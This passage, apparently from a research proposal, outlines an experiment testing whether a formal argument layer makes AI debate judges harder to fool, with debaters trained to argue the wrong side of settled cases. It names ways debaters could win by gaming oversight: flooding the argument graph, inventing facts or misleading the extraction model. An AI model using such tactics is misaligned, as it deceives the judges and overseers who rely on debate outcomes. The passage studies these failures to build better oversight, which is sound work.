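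To test whether the formal layer makes debates harder to win with invalid moves, researchers could train one group of debaters to win before an LLM judge and another to win before a hybrid system. Both groups would argue the wrong side of cases that the policy's owners had already decided. If the second group won less often after the same amount of training, the formal layer would have helped. The researchers should also read the winning transcripts, since debaters might succeed by flooding the graph, inventing facts or misleading the model that extracts the arguments, and each would need a different remedy.
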